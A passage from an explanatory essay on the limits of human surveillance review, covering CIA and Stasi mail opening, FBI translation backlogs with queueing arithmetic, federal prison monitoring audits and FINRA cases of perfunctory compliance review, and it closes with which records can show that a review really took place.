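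Both reviews recommended proper evaluation, but the CIA followed neither recommendation. The project ended because of William Cotter, a former CIA officer who had become the Post Office's chief inspector and knew that agents were opening the mail. In early 1973 Cotter insisted that the CIA get approval from higher up or stop by February 15. Schlesinger was not convinced that the results justified the risk of exposure, and the CIA closed the project on February 15.

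### The Stasi's Department M

The Stasi's Department M checked mail on a much larger scale. The standard handbook on the department is Hanna Labrenz-Weiß's *Abteilung M* (2023). East Germany's constitution nominally guaranteed the secrecy of the post. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the online collection of the Stasi Records Archive, the department's last head admitted in November 1989 that no clear law authorised its work.

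Department M had secret rooms in all 15 of the country's letter-sorting offices, where it posed as a section of the postal service called Department 12. Stasi officers in postal uniforms sorted through all the mail. They paid closest attention to international letters, letters to and from East Berlin and the district capitals, and letters from postboxes along the transit routes. Large boards displayed the names and addresses that other Stasi departments wanted watched. An order could cover one person, a house, a street, a whole town or everyone in an occupation. Officers also pulled out letters that looked suspicious from the outside. The department's governing directive called this searching by features and gave officers official criteria for it, whereas the CIA's agents had only their own preferences.

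Couriers took the selected letters to Stasi buildings, where staff steamed them open, read them, copied many of them and resealed them. From the 1970s the department increasingly used automatic letter openers, sealing machines and X-rays. It normally had twelve hours before the post office had to start delivering the mail. According to the Museum für Kommunikation Frankfurt's *Postkontrolle*, staff made the postmark illegible if a letter took much longer. Presumably they did this so that the recipient could not tell when it had been posted.

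The time limit became harder to meet when the East and West German postal services agreed to speed up mail between the two countries. In 1984 the Stasi merged Department M with a department that checked parcels and mail from the West, which removed some duplicated work. The number of staff had already risen by 41.5 percent between 1979 and 1983.

In earlier years the system had also depended on ordinary postal workers, who were not always willing. According to a witness statement from the late 1950s or early 1960s in the West German collection *Unrecht als System*, staff who had promised to watch for suspect mail often let it through, so the authorities made the heads of the main post offices personally responsible.

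### What could a very large staff do?

In October 1989 Department M had 2,192 officers, 516 at its Berlin headquarters and the rest in the districts. The historian Wenke Wilhelm writes in *Pakete am laufenden Band* (2015) that the Stasi and the customs service together intercepted and checked 50,000 to 70,000 letters a day from the 1980s. A chart in the same article appears to put East Germany's total at 1.3 billion letters in 1989. If so, the two services checked between one and two letters in every hundred, roughly the share that Angleton proposed for New York.

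Department M's coverage was still far more intrusive than the CIA's, because it extended to a whole country's domestic mail and officers looked at the outside of every letter. But secret opening took a lot of labour. Even if Department M had done all the work without the customs service, each officer would have accounted for only about 23 to 32 letters a day, or one every 15 to 21 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Reading a typical letter takes a minute or two. Most of the remaining time must have gone on managing staff and on sorting, carrying, opening, copying, resealing and filing letters, and machines would have shortened only the opening.

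With this effort, the Stasi could do several things that the CIA's small team could not. It withheld letters to Western media. Officers compared handwriting to identify anonymous writers, which led to interrogations and sometimes arrests. They took about 32 million Deutschmarks from envelopes between 1984 and 1989 and handed it to the state. The department also reported on the public mood.

It is much less clear how many spies mail opening caught. The Stasi-Mediathek states that postal and telephone surveillance helped considerably with counter-espionage. It gives vague estimates that about 10,000 Germans spied on East Germany for the West German foreign intelligence service between 1949 and 1989, and that the East Germans detected and arrested about 4,000 agents of West German services. These arrests came from every kind of surveillance, including informers and double agents, and nobody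 has worked out how many began with an opened letter. There is also no reliable information on how many agents went undetected, so the archive considers a final judgement on the Stasi's effectiveness impossible for now.

More surveillance did not stop the Stasi from misreading what it found, and opening more letters would not have helped, because its officers wrongly assumed that Western intelligence services were behind most political dissent. In the early 1970s the Stasi believed an impostor's story and classed 144 East Germans as elite Western agents. Many of them were convicted.

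Department M also failed to keep its work secret from the people it watched. Wilhelm writes that East Germans and their Western correspondents always knew about the checks. In 1985 a woman in Erfurt wrote to a friend in Hamburg that someone had opened her parcel and had surely read the letter too, but that one had to be prepared for that. Anyone who knew about the checks could leave out political opinions, and the department's reports on public mood would then have had the same bias as the French army's in the First World War.

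The delays were also noticeable. Within East Germany, 90 percent of mail arrived in one or two days, but letters and parcels between the two German states could take far longer, and Wilhelm identifies mail control as a considerable cause. When the Stasi closed its secret rooms in November 1989, the head of Berlin's railway post office drew up a plan for faster delivery, according to a document in the Stasi-Mediathek.

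### The copies that stayed on file

The CIA kept its photographs of the letters. In 1976, three years after the project ended, it still had them, including some from 1955. Its computer index had almost two million entries, many times the number of letters opened, so most entries probably came from envelopes. Angleton defended the project partly by citing this archive, arguing that a letter that meant nothing when it arrived might become useful if the writer's name came up later. That was possible, but someone had to think to look in the right index, and the 1961 review had found that an ordinary search might not turn up the letter.

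The Stasi made more systematic use of its records. When officers identified a connection between a sender and a recipient, they could add it to a card index. Under a directive in the Stasi-Mediathek, Department M and other parts of the Stasi were to use these indexes when checking on people. A harmless letter could therefore affect someone years later, even if nobody read it again.

A secretly copied letter might be a valuable lead but still be unusable as evidence in court. Schulze (1988), in a thesis for the Stasi's own law school, explained that investigators could not always turn a secretly read letter into official evidence afterwards. They could consider searching the recipient's home for the original.

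Some of the surviving copies seem to have been of little use. The Bundesarchiv's *Kopien von Einschreiben von DDR-Bürgern* (1989) catalogues a file of registered letters from 1989 that includes East Germans' entries for quiz shows on West German channels, as well as letters to the British prime minister, the Soviet embassy and a West German journalist.

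## Why do backlogs persist when more staff are hired?

Recording equipment can fill an archive with telephone calls that nobody has heard, whereas someone had to handle each letter that the CIA or the Stasi copied. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the FBI recorded far more foreign-language conversations and hired hundreds of linguists to listen to them. Government auditors found a large backlog each time they checked, in 2004, 2005 and 2009.

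### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive every day and the staff can read 900. The backlog grows by 100 a day and reaches 36,500 after a year. If the institution then hires enough people to read 1,000 a day, the backlog stops growing, but the 36,500 messages are still there. To clear them within another year, the staff must read 1,100 a day, 22 percent more than at the start. But if arrivals grow by 15 percent a year, they pass 1,100 a day after about eight months and the backlog starts to grow again.

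How long a message waits depends on the order in which staff read, as well as on the size of the backlog. In either order, the backlog is 36,500 messages at the end of the first year. If staff read in order of arrival, a message that arrives then waits about 41 days. If they read the newest first, they read nine in ten messages on the day of arrival and never read the others. Reading the newest first makes sense for material that quickly becomes outdated, as long as the institution accepts that it will probably never read the rest.

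Queues also form when staff can read more messages than arrive on average. Messages come in bursts, some take longer to read than others, and readers who run out of work in the morning can't save the idle time for the afternoon rush. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, one reader takes messages in order of arrival, and both the gaps between arrivals and the reading times vary at random. The average time from a message's arrival to the end of its reading is then 1/(capacity − arrivals). With capacity for 1,000 messages a day and 950 arriving, that is a fiftieth of a working day, or about ten minutes. If arrivals rise by four percent, to 990, the average time becomes five times as long, at a tenth of a day, or 48 minutes. At 1,000 arrivals, the queue never settles at an average length.

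The effect of hiring therefore depends on how an institution's review capacity compares with the number of messages it receives. If 990 messages arrive each day, raising daily capacity by 4 percent, from 1,000 to 1,040, cuts the average time between a message's arrival and the end of its review by four-fifths. If 1,000 arrive each day and capacity is only 900, a 4 percent increase still leaves the backlog growing, by 64 messages a day instead of 100.

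### More linguists and more recordings

The FBI's linguists translate foreign-language material and are also its first reviewers, deciding which conversations to pass on to agents and analysts. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (2004), their number rose 37 percent, from 883 in 2001 to 1,214 in April 2004. Funding for the language program rose from $21.5 million to nearly $70 million.

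The FBI collected material faster than it added linguists. Between fiscal years 2001 and 2003, audio in the main counterterrorism languages rose by 45 percent and text by 566 percent, though text started from a very low level. The FBI's planning assumed that a full-time linguist could review 1,000 hours of audio or 50,000 pages of text a year. At that rate, the material in the main counterterrorism and counterintelligence languages would have needed about 477 linguists in 2001 and 762 in 2003, an increase of 60 percent.

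From October 2001 to December 2003, the FBI collected 1,675,268 hours of audio for counterterrorism and counterintelligence but did not review 499,611 of them (30 percent). The next two audits found that the unreviewed share had fallen slightly while the number of unreviewed hours kept rising.

| Audio collected up to | Linguists | Hours unreviewed | Share of hours collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2003 | 1,214 (April 2004) | 499,611 | 30% |
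| March 2005 | 1,338 | 707,742 | 27% |
| September 2008 | 1,298 | about 1.2 million | 25% |

The last row comes from summaries of the 2009 audit on Privacy SOS, a civil liberties website, and in Talking Points Memo's *IG Report*. The number of linguists comes from the Inspector General's later testimony. The row is not fully comparable with the others because it leaves out 2002 and includes some criminal cases.

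Growth in collection can't fully explain why backlogs persist. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General recalculated the earlier totals in 2005, so two periods can be compared. From January 2004 to March 2005, the FBI collected about 61,000 hours of audio a month, slightly less than the 62,000 a month of the previous 27 months. Its linguists reviewed about 46,000 hours a month, up from 44,000. This was an increase of only 3 percent, although the average number of linguists was probably about a fifth higher. Reviewing extra text explains little of the difference, since all the text collected in fiscal 2004 amounted to work for about 60 linguists. These rough data suggest that most of the added staff time went to work other than reviewing this audio.

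The backlog was still growing by about 15,000 hours a month. By its planning standard, the FBI would have needed about 180 more full-time linguists to stop the growth, and another 700 working for a year to clear the existing backlog.

### Where did the extra staff time go?

Some of the new linguists only replaced people who had left. The FBI hired 626 between September 2001 and April 2004, but 295 left, for a net gain of 331. About two-thirds of the workforce were contractors, who were not obliged to be available. Those assigned to counterterrorism and counterintelligence worked an average of 29 hours a week. Linguists also helped with interviews, searches and criminal cases, and a terrorism prosecution could occupy the most skilled of them for months with word-for-word translations and court testimony.

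Linguists also can't easily substitute for one another. In the two and a half years after the attacks, the FBI received material in 72 languages and had people who could handle 56 of them. Each language has its own queue, so a Mandarin speaker with spare time can't shorten the Pashto queue. By March 2005 the FBI had reached its target staffing in 23 of 52 languages. It also had to translate the federal prisoners' delayed Arabic letters.

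New linguists also made work for experienced ones. Under a policy introduced in 2003, a colleague had to check everything a new linguist produced in the first three months. None of the four offices that the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General examined did this in full, because their managers needed the linguists who would do the checking to keep up with incoming material. Linguists with more than a year's service were supposed to have an annual check. The four offices had completed 151 of these for 258 linguists, and 17 were unsatisfactory. At first the checks also left out conversations that linguists had marked "not pertinent", so a second linguist could not catch what the first had missed. The FBI added a random selection of these conversations to the checks in December 2004.

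Much of the program's funding was temporary. The final budget for 2004 was $66.1 million, of which $38.5 million came from a one-off supplement. Only $9.3 million of that supplement continued into 2005, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, and total funding fell to $36.2 million. A one-off grant can pay contractors to work through old recordings but can't fund the permanent capacity needed to keep up with new ones.

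### Thirteen months to hire a linguist

The FBI had many applicants but hired few of them. On September 17, 2001, its director appealed for speakers of Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Mandarin, and the bureau received more than 20,000 applications in all languages within 30 days. Over 90 percent of the applicants it processed for contract work failed to get through the language tests, security interview, polygraph and background investigation. In early 2004, the FBI was hiring one applicant for every 19 it processed.

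Successful linguist applicants took about 13 months to get through the FBI's hiring process. The FBI expected the work in its main counterterrorism languages to grow by at least 15 percent a year, so there would be about 16 percent more of it by the time a linguist started than when the process began. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General put the delay at 16 months in 2005. Glenn Fine, the Inspector General responsible for all three audits, told Congress in *Recent Inspector General Reports Concerning the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2010) that it had risen to about 19 months. He also reported that in 2008 the FBI had met its hiring targets in only two of 14 critical languages.

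A consulting firm hired by the FBI found that job applications spent more than 70 percent of the processing time waiting for someone to work on them. Its study did not cover the final decision on security clearances. Hiring was meant to reduce the translation backlog, but applications were backlogged too, and the FBI could presumably have shortened that delay without lowering its standards.

The vetting itself is easier to defend. The *Department of Justice Statement for the Record* (2010) notes that many applicants have extensive foreign connections, which take time to check, and that a hostile government or terrorist group might try to place someone in the FBI. Reviews of contract linguists already at work give this concern some support. By May 2004 the FBI had completed 193 reviews and suspended 12 linguists after deceptive or inconclusive polygraphs, though it later reinstated two of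 them.

### Recordings that never reached a linguist

The FBI could send recordings over a secure network to offices with spare linguists. Pooling work this way is a good remedy for uneven queues, but the transfers often failed. At one field office, nobody was checking whether recordings had gone out as programmed, and auditors found counterterrorism audio more than two weeks old that should have been sent immediately.

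In April 2004, FBI policy required linguists to review recordings from al-Qaeda cases within 12 hours of interception, but 36 percent of the al-Qaeda recordings forwarded to the translation centre at headquarters that month took longer than that just to arrive. About one in nine took more than 15 days. Delays varied by language. In one language, 588 of 593 recordings arrived within 12 hours, while in another, 45 of 47 took more than a month. Hiring more linguists at headquarters would not have shortened these delays, because they occurred before the recordings arrived there.

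A modest technical fix could do as much as a large round of hiring. Contractors at the FBI's Washington field office found a way to remove certain unintelligible recordings before linguists reviewed them. In April 2004, this removed almost 30,000 calls lasting more than 1,800 hours. At that rate, it saved the work of about 22 full-time linguists. To hire that many, the FBI would have had to process 300 to 400 applicants.

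Storage was a more serious problem because when an office's system filled up, it automatically deleted older recordings, including some that nobody had heard. In three of the eight offices tested in 2004, the deleted files may have included unheard al-Qaeda recordings. Copies survived on archive disks, so the loss was not necessarily permanent, but the copies were not marked as reviewed or unreviewed. Staff would not know to retrieve one unless an agent noticed that calls from a certain period were missing. A linguist who retrieved a batch had to listen to all of it, including any recordings a colleague had already heard.

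Offices with a lot of audio to review were the most likely to delete recordings before anyone had listened to them, so the offices furthest behind were also the most likely to lose track of what they had. When the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General tested eight offices again in 2005, it found no deletions of unreviewed counterterrorism recordings. Six offices had still deleted unreviewed counterintelligence recordings from their working systems, though they had archived them.

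### Was the counterterrorism backlog 47,000 hours or 4,770?

For years the FBI had no reliable way to count the material it had not reviewed. In 2004, field offices compiled figures by hand from several sources and sent them on a word-processor form to headquarters, where staff typed them into a spreadsheet. Offices with a lot of material needed about a week to prepare each report. By 2005 the FBI was testing an automated system, but it had wiped all the data loaded before September 2004, so some older unheard recordings might never be counted. The system also could not yet show how old the backlog was. Some linguists did not know how to search their office's system for everything that still needed review.

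The measured size of the backlog also depended on how it was counted. In 2004 the auditors added up unheard audio in the languages usually associated with counterterrorism and got 123,638 hours. The FBI counted by case and got 4,086. The auditors' figure overstated the counterterrorism backlog because it included some recordings from counterintelligence cases. But counting by case produced two very different numbers, one straight from the FBI's surveys and one that field offices had "refined" by removing what they considered errors.

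| Counterterrorism audio backlog | Unrefined hours | Refined hours |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003 (unrefined) and April 2004 (refined) | 24,786 | 4,086 |
| March 2005 | 38,514 | 8,354 |
| September 2008 | about 47,000 | 4,770 |

The 2009 dispute was about the last row of the table. The FBI said it had cut its backlog by 40 percent, apparently by comparing 4,770 hours with 8,354 in March 2005. Measured from April 2004 instead, the refined backlog rose by 17 percent. The unrefined figures rise throughout the table, though the 2008 figure may not cover the same years as the others.

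The refined figure left out duplicates, recordings from inactive cases or made under expired court orders, and recordings entirely in English. The Justice Department argued that the auditors had overstated the backlog, because the FBI sometimes moved recordings between offices or reloaded them for further analysis, and the auditors counted these as unreviewed even if someone had already heard them. This is a good reason to reject the figure of 47,000. Fine agreed that the true number was lower, but thought it was probably higher than 4,770. Nobody had verified the refinements, and they covered only one of the FBI's collection systems, though the FBI believed this system held almost all of its counterterrorism audio.

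Leaving out the English recordings is reasonable when counting what linguists have to translate, but misleading when counting what the FBI has not heard. Talking Points Memo reports that in 2008, two of the FBI's highest-priority counterterrorism investigations had 740 hours of unreviewed audio in English. The FBI could still truthfully say, in a statement published by Lengel, that it had reviewed all the *foreign-language* material in its highest-priority cases that year, which a hurried reader might take to mean that it had reviewed everything.

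By the FBI's planning standard, 4,770 hours would take five linguists a year, and 47,000 hours would take 47 linguists a year. Either was manageable for a workforce of about 1,300. Nobody seriously disputed that the counterintelligence backlog was enormous. At around 1.1 million hours, it would have occupied most of that workforce for a year.

The refined counts for 2004 and 2005 probably show short-term changes more reliably than the true size of the backlog. They fell to 2,504 hours in July 2004, then more than tripled by March 2005. Such swings are typical when review capacity only just exceeds the amount of new material arriving, although a few large new cases could have had the same effect.

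### Did the unheard recordings matter?

After the 2005 audit, the FBI's main defence was that its linguists dealt with the most important material first. Its *Press Response Regarding OIG Audit on Language Services* (2005) stressed that its highest-priority counterterrorism cases had no backlog and that the overall counterterrorism backlog was about 1.5 percent of the audio collected. The auditors had confirmed the first point, but they also found that 72 percent of the remaining hours came from cases at the second-highest of five priority levels, so the backlog was not limited to low-priority material.

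In 2004 the FBI's language program did not have a complete list of al-Qaeda case numbers, and the counterterrorism division had not ranked all its cases. By 2005 the divisions were meeting weekly to update their priorities. The FBI had also dropped its rule that linguists must review all al-Qaeda material within 12 hours. Its deputy director told the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General that the goal had been unreasonable given the number of linguists, and that not every al-Qaeda case was of the highest priority. Officials now expected linguists to review the highest-priority material within 24 hours. Three of eight offices missed this target on all three test days that April.

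The counterintelligence backlog was largely deliberate, because the FBI had no plan to clear it. The Justice Department said in 2010 that the FBI reviewed more than 99 percent of its counterterrorism audio but did not have the resources to review all its counterintelligence audio, which was nearly five times as large. It expected some of the lower-priority material to go unheard.

FBI officials gave two further reasons not to worry. They told the auditors in 2004 that the intelligence value of old recordings may fade completely over time, particularly in counterintelligence. They also said that the FBI stored many recordings in case later information made them worth hearing. These reasons conflict, but each could be true of different recordings. The second resembles Angleton's case for keeping the CIA's copied letters and has the same weakness, because a stored recording is useful only if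 someone can find it. That was doubtful when offices were deleting unheard files and archiving others without a record of what they had reviewed.

Some of the audio was certainly noise. The FBI believed that most of the counterintelligence backlog was either unusable or in storage until something pointed to it, but it could not say how much fell into either category. It could have found out with fairly little effort by having linguists listen to 1,000 recordings picked at random. But such a sample could not have ruled out a handful of vital conversations among hundreds of thousands of hours. If one recording in 10,000 mattered, the sample would miss all of them about nine times in ten.

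A small backlog would not have guaranteed that the FBI acted on what it reviewed, either. It read Hasan's emails before the Fort Hood attack, amid a volume of data that the 9/11 Review Commission's *The Sum of Five Cases* (2015) calls "crushing", a word taken from an earlier inquiry.

The 2009 audit seems to be the last detailed public count. In 2015 the same commission still wanted the FBI to hire more linguists (Guensburg, 2015, *Report Cites 'Significant Gap' in FBI's Intelligence Goals, Practices*). According to the Justice Department's fiscal 2027 budget request for the FBI, the bureau's workforce can handle 142 languages and dialects, and demand for highly qualified linguists "continues to increase". The FBI's language analysts still deal with the highest-priority material, but the request's description of the language program does not include the amount left unreviewed.

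## What happens when the rule is to read everything?

Between 2002 and 2004, three of the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 wrote about 90 letters to Islamic extremists from ADX Florence in Colorado, the highest-security federal prison in the United States. One recipient was the alleged leader of a plot to blow up the National Justice Building in Madrid. Others belonged to a Spanish terrorist cell with links to suspects in the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the FBI agent assigned to the prison did not watch its terrorist inmates closely until August 2004, when Spanish authorities told the FBI about the letters.

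The FBI dealt with its backlog of recordings by setting priorities and leaving some recordings unheard. The Federal Bureau of Prisons had a stricter rule for terrorists and other inmates it considered high-risk. Its staff were supposed to read all their mail and listen to all their telephone calls.

### Ten prisons that missed the target

After the press reported on the letters in 2005, inspectors visited ten federal prisons and interviewed 163 of the bureau's employees and managers. The bureau had never put its rule about mail in writing, but a senior official confirmed that it expected staff to read everything. Staff at all ten prisons said they did not manage to read it all. At seven, they said they were reading less than they had a year earlier, because the bureau had moved positions out of the offices that read the mail.

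Nobody knows how far short of the target staff fell, because the Bureau of Prisons kept no figures on how much mail inmates sent or how much of it staff read. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General had to rely on what staff said. Staff at all ten prisons admitted missing the target, which makes their accounts more believable, even though overworked people have a reason to exaggerate their workload.

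Staff read other inmates' mail at random, with no target. When the inspectors asked the prisons to count their incoming mail for a short period, the share that staff read ranged from 0.3 percent to 75 percent. An inmate on the watch list who had letters sent to another prisoner would therefore have run almost no risk of staff reading them in one prison and a large risk in another. Outgoing mail got more attention because officers on the midnight shift had time to read it.

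The evidence on telephone calls is firmer because the telephone system counted them. When inmates on an "Alert" list, including those convicted of terrorism, made calls, a signal went off so that staff could listen live. Eight of the ten prisons did not consistently monitor all of these calls. ADX Florence monitored fewer than half of its Alert calls in fiscal year 2005.

### How a check becomes perfunctory

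Managers can count unread letters, but they can't tell from the count which of the other letters were read too quickly. At two of the prisons, managers sent mail readers to cover vacant security posts. The readers told the inspectors that when they did get to the mail, they rushed it and risked missing valuable intelligence.

Because of the three-month rotations, permanent staff had to train a new monitor every quarter. This left the people who knew the inmates best with less time to read their letters, and the new monitors probably left soon after learning what to look for. The bureau had given supervisors one three-day intelligence course, and all employees got an hour of training a year.

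Foreign-language mail went mainly to staff who volunteered to translate it on top of their normal jobs. The bureau did not require them to pass a language test and had no procedure for randomly checking their work. Some translations were faulty, and such errors are hard to catch because the person relying on a translation usually can't read the original. The FBI handled the mail of the most restricted inmates, and its delays of up to 18 months with Arabic letters left plenty of time for someone outside to carry out a plan.

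A second study by the same office, DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Monitoring of Inmate Communications* (2020), describes a check that met the requirement but achieved very little. The FBI has to listen live to every call by the most restricted terrorist inmates so that someone can cut off a dangerous conversation. When auditors watched this at a federal jail in New York, staff were playing the call through computer speakers next to a speakerphone while an FBI translator in Florida listened over the phone. No agent was on the line. An FBI official said the translator's presence satisfied the rule, but the translator told the auditors he could hardly hear anything.

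At ADX Florence, staff sometimes taped two telephone handsets together for the same purpose. A prison official said the problem had gone on for more than eight years. The FBI received a clearer recording after each call, so it did not lose the content, but by then it was too late to interrupt the call.

### More than 800 million emails

Only eleven federal prisons offered inmates email in 2006, but all federal prisons did by 2009. The bureau had expected email to reduce the number of letters, but when it introduced email at 17 prisons, the volume of letters fell only slightly. From January 2015 to mid-September 2017, inmates sent more than 390 million emails and received more than 420 million, a combined total of around 820,000 a day. At 60 emails an hour, reading them all would have taken about 2,900 full-time employees.

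The rule required prison staff to review every email to or from a high-risk inmate, but only an unspecified share of the rest. High-risk inmates sent or received 1.7 million emails in the six months to February 2018. Reviewing them would have taken about 34 full-time readers at 60 emails an hour, or 92 at the pace of the FBI agent who read Hasan's messages. Either number seems feasible for a national prison system, but the same staff also had letters, calls and other duties to handle, and several told the auditors that they could not possibly meet both email requirements.

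According to the bureau's records, they came very close to doing so for high-risk inmates.

| High-risk inmates' communications | Total | Recorded as unreviewed | Did auditors test how complete the recorded reviews were? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, all prisons, August 2017 to February 2018 | 1,714,021 | 0.8% | No, the system did not log reading time |
| Letters, all prisons, 2015 to 2017 | 2,634,644 | 0.1% | No, prisons counted by hand |
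| Calls of over a minute, seven locations, January 2015 to September 2017 | about 331,400 | 0.01% | Yes, staff had heard only part of 21% |
| Video sessions, 2015 to 2017 | 2,575 | 11.8% | No |

The email figure is the number of messages staff cleared, which may be quite different from the number they read properly. Auditors saw one employee reading inmates' emails while listening to inmates' calls. Another was monitoring calls while checking colleagues through a security checkpoint, with a television playing loudly. Staff said they could finish only by doing several things at once. The email system also released each message after an hour, whether or not anyone had read it, unless staff had put it on hold, so they could end up reviewing a message after it had gone out.

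The figure for letters is even less reliable, and the auditors doubted it. In January 2017 the security director of an entertainment company told the bureau that a high-risk inmate had written to a television host, claiming allegiance to ISIS and saying he was recruiting other prisoners to attack police and judges. By the bureau's count, staff left about one in 380 high-risk letters unread in 2016 and none in 2017, so they had probably recorded this one as read.

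Prison staff thought the best solution was to limit how many emails inmates could exchange, or to raise the charge of five cents a minute for using the system. The auditors agreed that reasonable limits were necessary. In the bureau's special monitoring units, a warden could already restrict an inmate to two emails a week. Such limits save reviewers time by restricting writers, as the field postcard did in the First World War.

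### Calls that staff only partly heard

The telephone system marked a call as monitored even if someone had listened to only a few seconds of it. But it also stored the exact time each employee opened each recording, and the auditors used these times to work out which calls staff had cut short. An employee who opened a ten-minute call at 1:05:00 and another at 1:07:30 could not have heard all of the first.

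The auditors applied this test to 53,675 calls by terrorist inmates that staff had marked as monitored. Staff had heard only part of 14,114 of these calls, or 26 percent, and in most of those cases less than a quarter of the call. For other high-risk inmates, the share was 20 percent. The share varied widely between jails, even within the same city. For terrorist inmates' calls, it was 49 percent at the federal jail in Brooklyn and 14 percent at the one in Manhattan, which suggests that local staffing or management made a large difference.

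These figures are probably too low. The test caught people who moved on to another call too soon, but it would have missed anyone who started a recording and then turned to emails. It may, however, have wrongly counted some calls that staff finished later.

Even so, monitoring had apparently improved a great deal since the first inspection. In 2005, ADX Florence left more than half of its Alert calls unmonitored. Later, staff at the Florence prison complex, which includes ADX Florence, seem to have played 79 percent of terrorist inmates' monitored calls to the end. The two groups of inmates are not identical, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the rule had some effect, even though staff did not fully comply.

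For ordinary inmates, the bureau required staff to monitor at least 5 percent of calls, and one region required 12 percent. In April 2017, staff at the seven locations monitored 20.8 percent. One employee admitted choosing one-minute calls to raise the percentage, and calls of a minute or less made up more than 14 percent of those monitored. Without those calls, the share monitored would still have been 17.7 percent, so the locations as a group did not need them to reach the minimum. A target based on minutes of conversation would remove the incentive to choose short calls.

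### The unread emails

A rule to read everything that high-risk inmates write works only if the bureau knows who they are. The auditors found 28 inmates with links to terrorism who were missing from the bureau's list, and the bureau agreed about 23 of them. Staff read a random selection of other inmates' emails and generally skipped those in foreign languages, because they could not order a translation without a specific reason.

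A keyword search can pick out some of the emails that random reading would miss. After the first inspection, the bureau had said it screened all messages against key words. In practice, the system highlighted a listed word only once an employee had opened the email. Staff could also run a report of every email containing a listed word, but the system did not alert them to new matches. Officials had shortened the national list, once four pages long, because it picked out so many harmless emails. Two of the prisons the auditors visited had added no words of their own.

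The auditors started with 32 terms, dropped the broader ones, and searched six months of all inmates' emails for the remaining ten. They found more than 7,000 unread emails containing at least one of these terms. Many presumably came from ordinary inmates, whose emails staff only had to sample, so leaving them unread did not necessarily break the rule.

The auditors then read 100 of the unread emails, ten for each word, and thought that eight needed a closer look. Four contained requests for publications by extremist writers, and two were from conversations about preparing for war and striking the enemy first. A counterterrorism officer working for the bureau found three of the eight worrying enough to recommend further monitoring of the inmates involved. The bureau later stopped monitoring two of the inmates and released the third. The audit does not mention any plot connected with the emails.

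By the auditors' standard, 92 of the 100 emails were false alarms, and by the bureau's standard 97 were. Officials had good reason to complain about a list that produced so many. But at 60 an hour, one person could have read all 7,000 in about three weeks, which is not much work for six months of email from an entire prison system. A short list of well-chosen words seems manageable, though the broader terms that the auditors dropped would have taken far more time to review. Eight percent of the 7,000 is not a valid estimate of how many needed attention, because the auditors read ten emails for each word, however common the word was.

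### Brokers' emails

American brokerage firms have to supervise the messages their employees send to customers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates these firms, lets them review a sample as long as its size is reasonable for the business. This rule is much easier to follow than the prisons' rule, but some firms' reviews have been just as perfunctory.

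A broker at Great Point Capital, a Chicago firm, sent customers more than a thousand misleading emails about private investments, dozens of which falsely described him as an investment banker. FINRA (2026) found that supervisors had marked the emails "compliant" without passing any on for further review. FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails* adds that the firm's system had flagged 130 of the emails and that supervisors had approved all 130. The firm did nothing about the broker until a regulator's request prompted an internal investigation. It settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The published accounts do not establish whether the supervisors read the emails and saw nothing wrong or approved them unread, and the firm's records would show "compliant" in either case.

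A case about trading reports provides clearer proof of false records. Jose Centeno, a compliance officer at the brokerage firm Canaccord Genuity, had to check daily lists of suspicious trades. In FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Jose L. Centeno* (2024), a disciplinary panel found that he had falsely marked 383 reports as reviewed, often spending a few seconds on a report that listed hundreds or thousands of trades. When his supervisors asked for evidence that he had checked one type of report, he marked a random selection of old ones. He admitted doing this to keep his job. The panel suspended him for a year and fined him $10,000.

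The software that stored most of these reports had logged the time of every action in a record that no user could alter. Similar records were decisive in the case of Thaddeus North, the compliance chief at a firm with about 50 brokers. According to FINRA's *Department of Enforcement vs. Thaddeus J. North* (2017), the firm's email archive showed that he had reviewed no emails in 13 of 27 months. He had also never read brokers' messages on Bloomberg's financial messaging service, because he did not know that he had to search for them separately. The firm's written procedures still had a placeholder for the sample size. North argued that the archive's reports on his reviews were unreliable because it had failed to preserve emails properly. The appeal panel rejected this because the reports came from a record of his searches, which the archive kept separately from the emails.

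As in the prisons, key words caused trouble at Raymond James Financial Services, which FINRA fined $2 million in 2017 after finding that millions of emails had escaped meaningful review over nine years. The firm had adjusted its list of suspicious words and phrases mainly to reduce false alarms, without periodically testing what the list missed. It also had too few people to review the emails the list flagged. Those reviewers must have welcomed a shorter queue, and misconduct in unflagged emails would not have appeared in any count.

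These cases come from enforcement actions, so they aren't evidence of how common perfunctory review is among brokers, but they show that it can go on for years before an outsider asks for the records.

### Which records would show a real review?

The most useful basic record is an unalterable log of who opened each message and when they opened and closed it. Even someone skimming at 1,000 words a minute needs 18 seconds for a 300-word email. If the log shows two seconds, the reviewer did not read it. Comparing the logs of different systems would also reveal employees who were recorded as reading emails and listening to calls at the same time.

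Such checks can take little work. The auditors identified the partly heard calls from data the prisons' telephone system already held. North's archive had also recorded his reviews automatically. A manager at either institution could have run the same comparison every month.

Timing data can prove that someone did not read a message, but not that they did. A reviewer who knows about an 18-second minimum can leave each email open for 20 seconds and look at something else. The employee who chose one-minute calls had adapted to one measure, and others would probably adapt to this one.

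Requiring a written reason for each decision makes it harder for supervisors to approve messages they haven't read. To explain why a broker's claim about an investment is acceptable, a supervisor has to know what the claim was. But writing reasons for thousands of harmless messages would use up much of the time available for reading. Asking for a reason on every flagged message that a supervisor approves, and on a small random sample of the rest, would be more practical.

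A reviewer's results over time can also reveal a problem if the messages that matter are common enough. Suppose colleagues with similar mail flag one message in a hundred. An equally careful reviewer would have less than a 1 percent chance of flagging nothing in 500 messages, so a blank record deserves a closer look. But if only one message in 10,000 deserves a flag, even a careful reviewer would probably flag nothing in 500, so a blank record is not evidence of a problem.

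When reviewers must read everything, managers still need a way to find out what a reviewer would notice. They can plant test messages, or have a second person read a random sample of the messages marked harmless without seeing the first verdict. If important messages are rare, the second reader will find few errors in a small sample, but can at least report whether the first reader's notes match the messages.

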